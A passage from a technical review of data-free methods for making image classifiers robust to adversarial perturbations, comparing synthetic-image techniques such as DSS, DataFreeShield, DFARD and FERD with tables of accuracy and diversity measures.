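| Contrastive model inversion | 91.7% | 68.4% | 37.2% |
| Fast50 | 93.3% | 74.8% | 39.5% |
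| NAYER | 92.8% | 72.1% | 38.6% |
| DM-KD | 93.7% | 77.6% | 53.6% |
| GenQ | 94.2% | 80.1% | 55.9% |
| PRISM | 94.7% | 83.5% | 65.1% |

The source of the images hardly matters with ten classes but makes a large difference with a thousand. With 100 classes, varied prompts and teacher guidance each added at most about five points alone, and together they added 5.6. Their benefits overlap, so the experiment does not show that greater diversity and a smaller distribution gap are separate requirements.

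PRISM's images contained useful variety that the original data lacked. On sketches of the same 100 classes, its student reached 35.2% accuracy, compared with 30.0% for a student trained on real photographs. Prompts for cartoons and paintings, generated by a language model, probably contributed to this gain. However, the comparison tests performance on unfamiliar styles, not robustness to adversarial attacks.

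*Towards Effective Data-Free Knowledge Distillation via Diverse Diffusion Augmentation* (2024) supplements model inversion with contrastive learning and diffusion-based augmentation to avoid duplicate or irrelevant samples.

### Removing the attack before classification

A pretrained diffusion model can make a classifier robust without adversarial training. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, place the diffusion model in front of the classifier and use it to clean the input:

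1. Make many copies of the input and add random Gaussian noise to each, which drowns out small adversarial changes.
2. Remove the noise with the part of a text-to-image model that normally sharpens low-resolution images. This part tends to preserve what an image shows instead of inventing new content.
3. Classify every cleaned copy and take a majority vote.

The vote comes with a mathematical guarantee. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a noisy copy gets the correct class with probability *p*, no change with a Euclidean length below

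$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ used in the Gaussian model. For σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, this safe distance is 0.64.

Choi, Jeong and colleagues then generate a few reference images from the class names and use them to fine-tune both the denoiser and the classifier. On ImageNet, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, this raised the robust accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 5.2% to 57.0%, compared with 51.0% for adversarial training on the real images. The guarantee covered 50.4% of the test images, whatever the attack. Clean accuracy was 70.4%, compared with 55.0% after adversarial training.

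These results provide little evidence about the diversity of training samples. Robust accuracy was already 56.2% without any fine-tuning on synthetic images, so nearly all of the gain came from the denoiser. The results are also not comparable with those for the usual ℓ∞ budgets. With an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, an attacker can change a 224 × 224 colour image by a Euclidean length of up to 6.1, about twelve times the budget used here. The defence also has to run a large diffusion model on many noisy copies of the image for every prediction, which an adversarially trained network does not.

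### What counts as data-free

Researchers call all of these methods "data-free", although some depend on far more data than others. Strictly, the term means that a developer has only the trained model, as with RDSKD, contrastive model inversion, Qimera and IntraQ. *ZOPGA-KD* (Mukherjee, Pulikunnel and colleagues, 2026) needs even less, because it uses only the teacher's outputs and not its weights. Like DFME, it estimates gradients from how these outputs respond to small changes in the input, but it uses the gradients to adjust each image directly instead of training a generator. Mukherjee and colleagues judge the result by the student's ordinary accuracy.

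DDIS, PRISM and the defence of Choi, Jeong and colleagues are data-free only in the weaker sense that they do not use the original training data. They rely on generators pretrained on other real data, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge when they attribute the generator's knowledge of natural images to large open-world datasets. Choi, Jeong and colleagues count a method as data-free if it does not use the target dataset. They mark their own method as data-free, but not a similar defence whose diffusion model was trained on ImageNet. NAYER is an intermediate case because it uses a pretrained language model but no pretrained image generator.

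The weaker sense may be enough to keep the original records private, since the developer never sees them. But it makes comparisons with inversion unfair, because Stable Diffusion learned from a vast number of web images and may even have seen some ImageNet photographs, which also came from the web. Its success is therefore consistent with the claim that samples made without real data lack diversity, as is the large rise in recall when real data enter through a generator.

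The weaker sense also assumes that the generator can depict the subject well, which is less likely for tissue samples or organ scans than for dogs and cars. On photographs of skin lesions, the defence of Choi, Jeong and colleagues gave CLIP a robust accuracy of only 17.6% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, compared with an average of 53.7% on eight standard image datasets. This is partly because CLIP recognised only 27.3% of the unaltered lesions. Still, the variety gained from a generator is least certain in the medical cases that make data-free training necessary.

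### Why compression needs less variety than robustness

A quantised network starts close to the desired solution, and training only has to correct rounding errors. At 4 bits, Zhong and colleagues reached 91.49% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 5,120 synthetic images, compared with 91.52% with real data. At 3 bits, where the rounding steps are more than twice as large, accuracy was 77.07% with synthetic images and 87.94% with real data, so the gap grew from 0.03 to 10.9 points. On ImageNet, the gap for MobileNetV1 similarly grew from 1.7 points at 5 bits to 8.3 at 4 bits. Synthetic images that are good enough for small corrections can be inadequate for larger ones, and making an ordinary network robust probably requires even larger changes.

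In distillation, the student can learn from the teacher's output on almost any image, because its only task is to copy the teacher. This is why even random inputs worked on SVHN. Adversarial training can't use the teacher this way, since the teacher gives wrong answers on attacked images. The student learns to keep its output stable when each synthetic image is perturbed within a small budget. If no synthetic image resembles a certain kind of photograph, the student gets no direct training in staying stable on such photographs, even if it classifies the clean versions correctly.

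Rewarding differences between samples may not solve this problem, because images that are easy to tell apart can still share a flaw, such as a plain green background. Shared errors can limit robustness, as they did in the Gaussian model.

Samples near class boundaries help a quantised network because its boundaries should match the teacher's. But in adversarial training, samples that mark the teacher's boundaries could hold the student back. The teacher is vulnerable because its boundaries pass too close to ordinary images, and adversarial training has to move them. Lee and colleagues later used RDSKD, Qimera and IntraQ for adversarial training, although none of them was designed for it.

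## Random loss weights, and how the techniques compare

Lee and colleagues tested RDSKD, Qimera and IntraQ alongside their own technique, diversified sample synthesis (DSS). DSS works like DeepInversion, except that it draws new loss weights at random for each batch of images.

### How diversified sample synthesis works

For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the procedure is as follows:

1. Fill a batch of 200 images with random noise and assign each image a class.
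2. Draw three random numbers between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Use them as the weights of the class, statistics and smoothness terms.
3. Adjust the pixels for 2,000 steps to lower the weighted loss. The weights stay the same throughout.
4. Save the batch and start again with new noise and new weights, until there are 60,000 images.

This gives 300 batches, each with its own weights. Lee and colleagues made only 10,000 images for each medical collection, so each of those sets was made with 50 different choices of weights. Drawing the weights adds practically no computing time. At the speeds they report, 60,000 images take about 4 GPU-hours with ResNet-20 as the teacher and 22 with WRN-28-10.

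Random weights spread the results, but only within a range set by the loss terms, as the earlier two-term loss, α₁*x*² + α₂(*x* − 10)², shows. With both weights fixed at 1, every run ended at 5. With random weights between 0 and 1, the results spread from 0 to 10, and half of them fall between 3.3 and 6.7. No positive weights can produce a result below 0 or above 10. DSS varies the balance between the three terms in the same way. If the teacher responds the same way whichever direction a horse faces, changing the weights does not push the optimiser to vary that direction.

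Only the ratios between the weights matter much, because Lee and colleagues use Adam, an optimiser that divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients. Doubling all three weights therefore hardly changes the result. The ratios vary widely. For any two terms, one weight is more than ten times the other in about 30 of the 300 batches, so some batches will contain images with little class information and others will contain images with hardly any smoothing.

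Lee and colleagues call the result "inter-batch diversity" in their conference slides. Within a batch, all 200 images share the same weights and differ only in their starting noise and assigned class, as in ordinary inversion. The statistics term still pulls each batch's averages towards the teacher's stored values.

In data-free quantisation, Qin and colleagues' DSG already varied the loss between images by emphasising the statistics of different layers for different images. Zhong and colleagues tested DSG and found that it hardly increased variety within a class, but they did not use it for adversarial training.

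### Eight sets of images for one network

The main comparison uses CIFAR-10, a WRN-28-10 network and a perturbation budget of 4/255. Lee and colleagues trained every student with the same loss. "Plain inversion" means inversion with fixed weights, and the three augmentations alter images made that way.

| Images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Recall | Coverage | JSD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
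| Qimera | 76.88% | 10.68% | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.514 |
| RDSKD | 10.00% | 10.00% | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.658 |
| IntraQ | 13.77% | 12.46% | 0.308 | 0.087 | 0.275 |
| Plain inversion | 91.46% | 36.34% | 0.535 | 0.101 | 0.253 |
| With Mixup | 90.61% | 36.43% | 0.641 | 0.084 | 0.322 |
| With Cutout | 92.59% | 34.39% | 0.535 | 0.034 | 0.443 |
| With CutMix | 91.90% | 34.79% | 0.845 | 0.084 | 0.328 |
| DSS | 88.16% | 41.40% | 0.830 | 0.163 | 0.211 |

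DSS has the most robust student, the highest coverage and the lowest JSD. But the results for RDSKD, Qimera and IntraQ provide little evidence about diversification.

RDSKD's training did not converge. The student started as a copy of the teacher, so it was accurate before training. It ended at 10% accuracy, the same as a network that always gives the same answer on ten equally common classes.

IntraQ's figures probably contain a misprint. Lee and colleagues list its accuracy as 36.13% under a ten-step PGD attack but 13.77% on clean images. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so a working attack should not raise accuracy by 22 points. If the clean accuracy is wrong, the AutoAttack figure may be wrong too.

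All three methods also make their images differently from DSS. Qimera and RDSKD train generators instead of adjusting each image directly. RDSKD does not use the teacher's stored statistics, although the loss term based on them supplied most of the useful information in DeepInversion. Han and colleagues left them out because they wanted a method that needs no information about the original data beyond the trained model's outputs. IntraQ adjusts images directly but uses its own losses, and Zhong and colleagues designed it to make 5,120 images for small corrections to a quantised network.

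Plain inversion has no diversification technique, yet its student was at least 23 points more robust than these three methods' students. Most of that gap must therefore come from something other than weak diversification. Unfamiliarity with the code probably doesn't explain Qimera's result, since three of its authors also worked on DSS. A fairer test would add Qimera's blended classes or IntraQ's cropping to plain inversion and change nothing else.

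The augmentations allow a better comparison with DSS because they start from the same kind of inverted images. None of them clearly improved robust accuracy on this network. Mixup appeared to add 4.5 points under ten-step PGD but added only 0.1 under AutoAttack. DSS added 6.5 points under PGD and 5.1 under AutoAttack.

### Where ordinary augmentation does better

Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison with the augmentations on SVHN and on two smaller networks. The table gives robust accuracy, with coverage in brackets:

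| Dataset and network | Plain inversion | With Mixup | With Cutout | With CutMix | DSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ResNet-20 | 41.03% (0.230) | 48.17% (0.241) | 48.29% (0.198) | 48.14% (0.225) | 45.50% (0.429) |
| SVHN, ResNet-56 | 54.38% (0.218) | 55.11% (0.226) | 53.80% (0.164) | 55.38% (0.189) | 56.54% (0.521) |
| SVHN, WRN-28-10 | 59.99% (0.147) | 54.70% (0.120) | 61.96% (0.060) | 61.16% (0.100) | 65.66% (0.232) |
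| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 14.61% (0.107) | 5.95% (0.128) | 17.32% (0.137) | 18.30% (0.175) | 19.09% (0.320) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 27.42% (0.136) | 27.87% (0.135) | 26.83% (0.113) | 27.86% (0.150) | 27.69% (0.550) |

DSS was the best method in four of the six cases. With ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, it came third, but the top three methods were within 0.2 points of one another. With ResNet-20 on SVHN, all three augmentations beat DSS by almost three points, although DSS had about twice their coverage.

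Longer training may explain why augmentation did so well with ResNet-20. Lee and colleagues trained ResNet-20 for 200 passes over the data and the two larger networks for 100. Robust overfitting usually increases with more passes, and augmentation helps to prevent it. Cutout and CutMix also helped ResNet-20 more than the larger networks on CIFAR-10. Mixup fits this explanation less well, since ResNet-20 lost more than eight points with it on that dataset.

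Cutout and CutMix, which are older and simpler, improved robustness in several of these cases, which counts against the claim that existing techniques do not help. Lee and colleagues say that earlier data-free diversification techniques do not improve robustness, which is consistent with their tests of Qimera, RDSKD and IntraQ. A developer could also combine Cutout or CutMix with DSS by making images with random loss weights and then cutting or pasting patches, but Lee and colleagues do not report such a combination.

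### How much the random weights add

Comparing DSS directly with plain inversion better isolates the effect of the weights. The next table shows what changed when Lee and colleagues replaced fixed weights with random ones. The results are ordered by the gain in coverage, and changes in accuracy are in percentage points.

| Dataset and network | Coverage | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
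| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | +0.062 | +5.06 | −3.30 |
| SVHN, WRN-28-10 | +0.085 | +5.67 | +0.61 |
| SVHN, ResNet-20 | +0.199 | +4.47 | −1.53 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | +0.213 | +4.48 | −4.75 |
| SVHN, ResNet-56 | +0.303 | +2.16 | −2.11 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | +0.414 | +0.27 | −0.05 |

Robust accuracy rose in all six cases. The gain of 0.27 points is too small to mean much, because repeated runs of the same adversarial training can differ by more than that. Four of the other gains exceed four points and are probably not due to chance.

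Clean accuracy fell in five of the six cases with DSS, but that sacrifice probably doesn't explain all of the gain in robustness. A developer can also trade clean accuracy for robustness without new images, by giving more weight to stability in the training loss. When Lee and colleagues raised this weight tenfold on CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 gained 2.7 points of robust accuracy and lost 2.5 of clean accuracy, and ResNet-20 gained 1.4 and lost 3.5. DSS gave a better trade-off between robust and clean accuracy on both networks.

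The benefit does seem to depend on the training loss. All the results so far come from a loss that Lee and colleagues designed for synthetic images, which uses the teacher's outputs as labels. They also report results for TRADES, though in separate tables for plain inversion and DSS. Together, the tables give these robust accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Network | TRADES, plain inversion | TRADES, DSS | Their loss, plain inversion | Their loss, DSS |
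|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 2.03% | 1.75% | 14.61% | 19.09% |
| ResNet-56 | 24.34% | 9.36% | 27.42% | 27.69% |
| WRN-28-10 | 37.96% | 37.08% | 36.34% | 41.40% |

With TRADES, random weights did not help any of the three networks, and they lowered robust accuracy on ResNet-56 by 15 points. Lee and colleagues do not discuss this pattern, but incorrect labels are a likely reason. TRADES trains the student to give each image its assigned class. When DSS draws a low weight for the class term, the teacher may not classify an image assigned to "horse" as a horse, and TRADES then trains on a wrong label. Lee and colleagues' loss avoids this problem by using the teacher's prediction for the finished image instead of the assigned class. DSS may therefore increase diversity but make the labels less reliable, in which case it helps only if the training does not rely on those labels.

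Random weights may also have changed the average balance between the terms. When Han and colleagues ran DeepInversion for comparison, they weighted the statistics term at 1 and the smoothness term at 0.000025, a ratio of 40,000 to 1. DSS would draw a ratio at least that high about once in 80,000 batches. If Lee and colleagues used similar fixed weights for plain inversion, DSS varied the smoothness term's importance and also made it far greater in almost every batch. Implementations can scale these terms differently, so the real shift may be smaller. Lee and colleagues do not report a run with all three weights fixed at 0.5, which would separate the gain due to the new average from the gain due to the variation.

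### Coverage as a predictor of robustness

Lee and colleagues attribute the better results of DSS images to their higher diversity. Coverage and robust accuracy both rose in all six comparisons with plain inversion. The augmentations are a harder test of this explanation because they raised coverage in some cases and lowered it in others. Across the 18 combinations of augmentation, network and dataset, coverage and robust accuracy moved in the same direction in ten and in opposite directions in eight, which is little better than chance. With Cutout on WRN-28-10 and SVHN, coverage fell by more than half, yet robust accuracy rose by two points.

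Sets with almost the same coverage can also train students with very different robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, coverage was 0.087 for IntraQ and 0.084 for plain inversion with Mixup, but their students' robust accuracy was 12.46% and 36.43%. Even if IntraQ's robust accuracy is a misprint, the Mixup and CutMix sets had equal coverage, and their students still differed by 1.6 points.

The size of the gains from DSS is even harder to explain by coverage. The more DSS raised coverage, the less it tended to raise robust accuracy, with a correlation of −0.95 across the six cases. Six cases are too few to conclude that extra coverage does harm. But if coverage were the main cause of the improvement, ResNet-56 should have gained the most, and it gained the least on both datasets. Network size does not explain this, because the smaller ResNet-20 and the larger WRN-28-10 both gained more.

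The other diversity measures were no better at distinguishing helpful augmentations from harmful ones. Recall rose in 17 of the 18 augmentation cases and JSD got worse in 17, while robust accuracy rose in 12. With WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, CutMix had the highest recall, but its student was less robust than the one from plain inversion. This is consistent with Naeem and colleagues' warning that unrealistic but varied images inflate recall. NDB was 88 for both IntraQ and DSS, although their students' robust accuracies differed by 29 points.

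Coverage may predict robustness poorly because training uses only part of what it measures. *Dataset Distillation via Drifting* (2026) found a similar mismatch in dataset distillation, which condenses a large dataset into a few synthetic images. The condensed ImageNet sets differed far more in coverage than in how well simple classifiers performed when trained on them. The paper's explanation is that a classifier only needs images that separate the classes, while coverage is higher when the images span each class. A robust classifier probably needs more than separation, because it must also be stable around unusual images. Coverage might therefore matter more for robustness than for clean accuracy, but the paper's classifiers were not adversarially trained, so its results don't test this.

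*Dataset Distillation via Drifting* also attributes much of its coverage to augmentations applied during synthesis. Lee and colleagues applied Mixup, Cutout and CutMix on top of inversion, and coverage usually fell. Augmenting during synthesis forces an image to remain useful after cropping or shifting, as IntraQ's cropping also does, and might be a better way to use augmentation in data-free training.

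Coverage scores are easier to judge when converted into numbers of real photographs. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* recommends a similar interpretation, in which a score corresponds to a certain share of good samples among useless ones. The formula that Naeem and colleagues derived for a perfect generator, solved for the number of samples *M*, gives

$$M = N\Big[(1-c)^{-1/k} - 1\Big]$$

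where *c* is the coverage and *N* is the number of real images it refers to. Assume the usual *k* = 5 and the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, since Lee and colleagues do not state their settings. The 60,000 DSS images from WRN-28-10 would then cover as much as about 1,800 new photographs, compared with 1,100 for plain inversion. For ResNet-56, the number rises from about 1,500 to 8,700. So the network whose images gained the equivalent of 700 photographs became five points more robust, and the one whose images gained the equivalent of 7,200 hardly improved.

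*Improving Diversity in Black-box Few-shot Knowledge Distillation* (2026) generates images from a small number of real CIFAR-10 photographs. Coverage was 0.18 for the photographs alone, 0.29 for images from a standard GAN, and 0.42 for images from the paper's own method. The photographs' score is slightly higher than the 0.163 of DSS on WRN-28-10, but differences in *k*, the feature network or the size of the sets could explain a gap this small.

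### Missing rivals and later work

The comparison leaves out some of the strongest alternatives to DSS. One is the extended version of DeepInversion, whose extra loss term rewards disagreement between teacher and student. Yin and colleagues define this term as

$$L_{\text{compete}} = 1 - \text{JS}\big(p_T(x),\, p_S(x)\big)$$

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the class probabilities that the teacher and a partly trained student give for the same image. Once the student has learned from the existing images, the term pushes new ones towards images that the teacher classifies correctly and the student does not. This method would have been a closer comparison than Qimera or RDSKD because it also adjusts images directly and uses the stored statistics. The comparison also omits contrastive model inversion and later quantisation methods such as TexQ, which, according to *SynQ*, tries to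 preserve the textures in synthetic images.

*Diversity-Driven Synthesis* (2024) makes small random changes to the teacher's weights before inversion, instead of randomising the loss. Each altered teacher leads to somewhat different images, which increases the variance of the synthetic set, according to the paper's analysis. Changing the teacher could alter which features the images contain, while changing the loss weights only alters the balance between fixed goals. However, the method is intended for dataset distillation, and the paper does not show whether the images make a student more robust.

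No one appears to have independently replicated the DSS results. Later research on robustness without data has mostly addressed the easier problem of passing robustness from an already robust teacher to a smaller student. *FERD* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reviews this research without mentioning DSS and does not include it among the five methods it examines. The difference in teachers makes results hard to transfer between the two problems. DFARD, which was designed for robust teachers, gave at most 0.08% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when Lee and colleagues used it with ordinary teachers, even at a perturbation budget of only 2/255.

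FERD nevertheless raises a problem for diversity measures. Li, Lu and colleagues found that students trained on equal numbers of synthetic images per class were much more robust on some classes than on others. FERD therefore makes more images of the weak classes. It attacks the synthetic images and measures the teacher's margin on them, which is the teacher's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. The lower a class's average margin, the more images it gets. If there were only two classes, with average margins of 2 and 1, the second would get 73% of the images.

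On CIFAR-10, FERD improved the robust accuracy of the weakest class by 6.4% under AutoAttack. FERD also makes other changes, so the altered proportions of its synthetic set account for only part of the gain. But that set would score worse on both JSD and NDB, because its proportions differ from those of the real data. The synthetic set that best reproduces the real distribution may therefore not be the most useful for robustness.

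The ranking of synthesis methods can also reverse from one dataset to another. *Out of Thin Air* (2023), which introduced DFARD, compared several methods with a robust teacher, a ResNet-18 student and a budget of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, the student trained with DeepInversion had a robust accuracy of 27.93%, compared with 22.25% for DAFL and 21.57% for DFQ, another data-free method. On CIFAR-100, DFQ reached 17.38%, DAFL 17.16% and DeepInversion 14.54%. Lee and colleagues compared DSS with other diversification techniques only on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which have ten classes each, so its advantage may not carry over to datasets with many more classes.

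## Whether low diversity is the main limit

Lee and colleagues combine DSS with a training loss designed for synthetic images and a rule for ignoring contradictory gradients. They call the whole method DataFreeShield. They also trained the same networks adversarially on the real CIFAR-10 photographs, which shows how far the method still falls short. For WRN-28-10, robust accuracy was as follows:

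| Perturbation budget | Real photographs | DataFreeShield | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 74.81% | 68.12% | 6.7 |
| 4/255 | 62.84% | 43.73% | 19.1 |
| 6/255 | 52.23% | 26.07% | 26.2 |
| 8/255 | 44.04% | 14.79% | 29.3 |

Clean accuracy does not explain the gap in robust accuracy, because at the largest budget it was 76.6% with synthetic images and 76.8% with photographs. Better training on photographs would widen the gap, since Gowal and colleagues reached 54.44% robust accuracy at 8/255 with the same type of network.

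In the Gaussian model, the number of samples needed for robustness grows with the square of the perturbation budget. A synthetic set equivalent to only a few independent samples should therefore fall further behind as the budget rises, as it does here. But a gap between the synthetic and real distributions would produce the same pattern, because an attacker can exploit a wrong weight whether the model learned it from repetitive images or from images unlike photographs.

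On SVHN at 8/255, WRN-28-10 reaches nearly the same accuracy under AutoAttack with real images (32.94%) as with synthetic ones (31.77%). This is probably because the real-data run failed. That network had 68.35% accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack, and lost more than half of it under AutoAttack. On the two smaller networks, real images were 19 and 22 points ahead.

Besides low diversity and the distribution gap, the shortfall could come from unreliable labels, sharp minima, networks that are too small, or a teacher that isn't robust.

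### Why robustness levels off at 60,000 images

An older result suggests that low diversity causes plateaus like the one at 50,000 to 60,000 synthetic CIFAR-10 images. *How good is my GAN?* (2018) trained ordinary classifiers on GAN-generated CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy levelled off at 15,000 to 20,000 images for the best GAN and at about 5,000 for a weaker one. The paper attributes this to low diversity in the generator's output, which makes additional samples redundant.

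A gap between the synthetic and real distributions also produces a plateau, because a model that has seen enough unrealistic images gains nothing from more of them. The Wasserstein bound on the remaining penalty does not distinguish the effect of this gap from that of low diversity.

Gains may level off sooner when generated images are repetitive than when they are unrealistic. A repetitive generator soon stops producing new kinds of images, while a student can keep learning about the images from a varied but unrealistic generator for much longer. Sehwag and colleagues saw gains up to ten million StyleGAN images. A plateau at 60,000 images therefore suggests repetition, but the level of robustness reached there could reflect either cause.

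Even this reading is uncertain, because Lee and colleagues kept the number of passes over the data fixed. Doubling the images therefore also doubled the weight updates, so part of the rise before the plateau may come from longer training.

Testing the student on new synthetic images from the same teacher would help show whether the images or the training limits its robustness. If the student were robust on those images but not on photographs, the problem would be that the synthetic images lack variety or realism. If it were weak on both, the problem would be the training. Lee and colleagues do not report this test.

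### Unreliable labels

The class assigned to an inverted image can be wrong, so Lee and colleagues train the student *S* on the teacher's outputs *T*, known as soft labels because they spread probability over several classes:

$$L = \mathrm{KL}\big(S(x),T(x)\big) + \lambda_1\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x'),T(x)\big) + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x'),S(x)\big)$$

Here *x* is a synthetic image, *x′* is the attacked version, and KL measures how much two lists of class probabilities differ. The first term trains the student to match the teacher's predictions on unaltered images. The second trains the student's prediction on the attacked image to match the teacher's prediction on the original. The third trains the student to make the same prediction before and after the attack. Both weights are 1 by default.

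The next table starts from plain inversion with TRADES, which trains on the assigned classes, and adds the three parts of DataFreeShield one at a time. The perturbation budget is 4/255, and the changes are in percentage points.

| Network | Start | Soft-label loss | DSS | Gradient refinement | Final | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 2.03% | +12.58 | +4.48 | +3.56 | 22.65% | 54.37% |
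| ResNet-56 | 24.34% | +3.08 | +0.27 | +2.82 | 30.51% | 56.54% |
| WRN-28-10 | 37.96% | −1.62 | +5.06 | +2.33 | 43.73% | 62.84% |

For ResNet-20, changing the loss helped almost three times as much as diversifying the images. For WRN-28-10, DSS gave the largest gain, but it closed only about a fifth of the original 25-point gap. The harm from low diversity could be larger than these gains, because DSS still left coverage far below that of real data.

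The order of the steps also affects the gains. If DSS is added first, switching from TRADES to the new loss raises robust accuracy by 17 points on ResNet-20, 18 on ResNet-56 and 4 on WRN-28-10. The same images can thus give very different results depending on the loss. With DSS images and ResNet-56, robust accuracy was 0.12% with the original loss of Mądry and colleagues, 9.36% with TRADES, 12.27% with a distillation loss called RSLAD, and 27.69% with the new loss. The student trained with the original loss had looked highly robust under ten-step PGD, where it scored 46.38%.

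Soft labels are only part of the explanation. RSLAD also uses the teacher's outputs, yet its robust accuracy on WRN-28-10 was 31.16%, lower than that of the two losses that rely on assigned classes (38.94% and 37.08%). Lee and colleagues also varied the weights of the terms in their own loss on WRN-28-10. Removing the third term reduced robust accuracy from 43.73% to 40.46%. Removing the second raised it to 45.08% but lowered clean accuracy by almost five points. With both removed, robust accuracy was zero. Much of the robustness therefore comes from keeping the student's own output stable, which needs no label for the attacked image.

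Unreliable labels were a serious problem for the small networks, but WRN-28-10 was still 19 points behind after the assigned classes were removed. Errors in the teacher's outputs could account for some of that gap, though this is hard to check on images that people cannot recognise. However, the experiments with unlabelled photographs showed that robust training tolerates many wrong labels when the images are good.

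### Sharp minima

Training settles at a minimum, a set of weights where the loss is low. A minimum is sharp if small changes to the weights raise the loss a lot, and flat if they don't. Lee and colleagues argue that flat minima matter more with synthetic data. The weights that suit synthetic images differ slightly from those that suit photographs, and this mismatch raises the loss on photographs only a little at a flat minimum but a lot at a sharp one.

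Their gradient refinement, GradRefine, tries to reach flatter minima by updating only the weights on which different batches agree:

1. Compute the gradient separately for *B* batches of images, for example 10.
2. For each weight in the network, average the signs of its ten gradients. If eight are positive and two negative, the agreement is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6.
3. If the agreement is at least 0.5 in either direction, add up the gradients with the majority sign and ignore the others. In this example, the update uses the eight positive gradients.
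4. If the agreement is lower, leave the weight unchanged. Seven positive and three negative gradients give 0.4, so that weight would stay as it is.

On CIFAR-10, this raised robust accuracy by 2.3 to 3.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 to 3.0 points. The results on SVHN conflict. WRN-28-10 reached 62.66% robust accuracy with refinement. Without it, the paper lists 65.66% in one comparison and 61.99% in another, so refinement either lowered robust accuracy by three points or raised it by less than one.

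Lee and colleagues plotted the loss around the final weights, and it looks flatter with refinement. But they also raised the learning rate in proportion to *B*, which could have changed the result by itself, so the gains on CIFAR-10 do not prove that sharpness was the problem. The number of batches also matters. With 40 batches, WRN-28-10 improved further, to 44.43%, while ResNet-20 collapsed to 10.35%.

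It is also unclear whether flatness causes robustness. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) found that sharper minima often appear when training includes data augmentation or other protection against overfitting, and that they can come with better robustness. By contrast, *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) argues that augmentation flattens the loss with respect to both the images and the weights. If that is right, sharpness and low diversity are not separate causes, because more varied images would lead to flatter minima.

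### Small networks

Capacity cannot be the main limit on the students' robustness, though it may contribute, since larger networks are more robust. ResNet-20 reached 54.37% when trained on photographs, while WRN-28-10, which has about 135 times as many weights, reached 43.73% with DataFreeShield.

Network size matters more with synthetic images than with photographs. Going from ResNet-20 to WRN-28-10 added 8 points with photographs and 21 with DataFreeShield. Part of the difference probably comes from the teachers, since each network learned from images synthesised from a normally trained version of itself. Larger students may also handle flawed images better, as Gowal and colleagues found when they mixed a few realistic images with many blurred ones.

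In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) measured how many real images a network is too small to learn robustly. For each architecture, they trained 60 networks on CIFAR-10, using six training methods with ten random starts each, and counted the training images that all 60 got wrong at the point of highest robust accuracy. Of the 50,000 training images, the small MobileNet-V2 networks all got 8,979 wrong, the ResNet-18 networks 5,217, and the WRN-28-10 networks 1,697, or only 3.4%.

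These images can do harm out of proportion to their number. In a simplified two-layer network, Lee and Chung proved that a student memorises random noise if its teacher is confident on images whose useful features the student cannot represent, but not if the teacher is uncertain on them. They studied robust teachers and real images, but inverted images might cause the same problem, because ordinary inversion optimises every image to make the teacher confident.

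### A teacher that is not robust

DataFreeShield starts with an ordinary teacher, whereas DFARD and FERD start with a robust one. The next table compares robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255:

| Teacher | Method | Student | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | DataFreeShield | ResNet-20 | 4.71% |
| Ordinary | DataFreeShield | ResNet-56 | 7.80% |
| Ordinary | DataFreeShield | WRN-28-10 | 14.79% |
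| Robust | DFARD | MobileNet-V2 | 27.90% |
| Robust | DFARD | ResNet-18 | 32.14% |
| Robust | FERD | MobileNet-V2 | 38.02% |
| Robust | FERD | ResNet-18 | 39.33% |

The students with robust teachers are far ahead, although their networks are smaller than WRN-28-10. Even DeepInversion, without the additions of DFARD or FERD, gave a ResNet-18 student 27.93% in *Out of Thin Air*, which introduced DFARD, and 25.19% in the comparison by Li and colleagues, who developed FERD. For comparison, Addepalli and colleagues reached about 50% with ResNet-18 and real photographs.

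A robust teacher can give the student better answers to copy, and its weights may also yield better images. One could separate these effects by synthesising images from a robust teacher and labelling them with an ordinary one, and then doing the reverse, but neither paper reports such a test. A robust teacher also doesn't solve the problem for a developer who has only an ordinary model, because someone must first train the teacher adversarially on real data.

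Still, the comparison shows that training on images made from a model's weights can produce much more robustness than DataFreeShield achieves. Any limit imposed by the images' diversity depends heavily on the teacher.

#### How DFARD changes the images

*Out of Thin Air* argues that data-free generators make the teacher too confident. If the teacher answers "horse" with a probability of 0.99, its output contains little information about how the image resembles other classes. DFARD therefore gives the class term less weight as confidence rises:

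$$L_{\text{generator}} = \lambda L_{\text{class}} + (1-\lambda)L_{\text{disagree}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{C \times \text{average confidence}}$$

*C* is the number of classes, and *L*_disagree is low when the teacher and student give different answers. With ten classes, λ is 0.2 when average confidence is 0.5 and 0.11 when it is 0.9. This rule alone raised ResNet-18's robust accuracy from 23.95% to 29.92%.

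DFARD also adjusts the temperature, a number that controls how evenly the soft labels spread probability over the classes. The temperature is *C* times the average difference in confidence between teacher and student, with a minimum of 1. With *C* = 10, if the teacher's confidence is 0.9 and the student's is 0.5, the temperature is 4, which makes the labels softer and easier to match. As the difference shrinks, the temperature falls. With this adjustment added, robust accuracy reached 32.14%.

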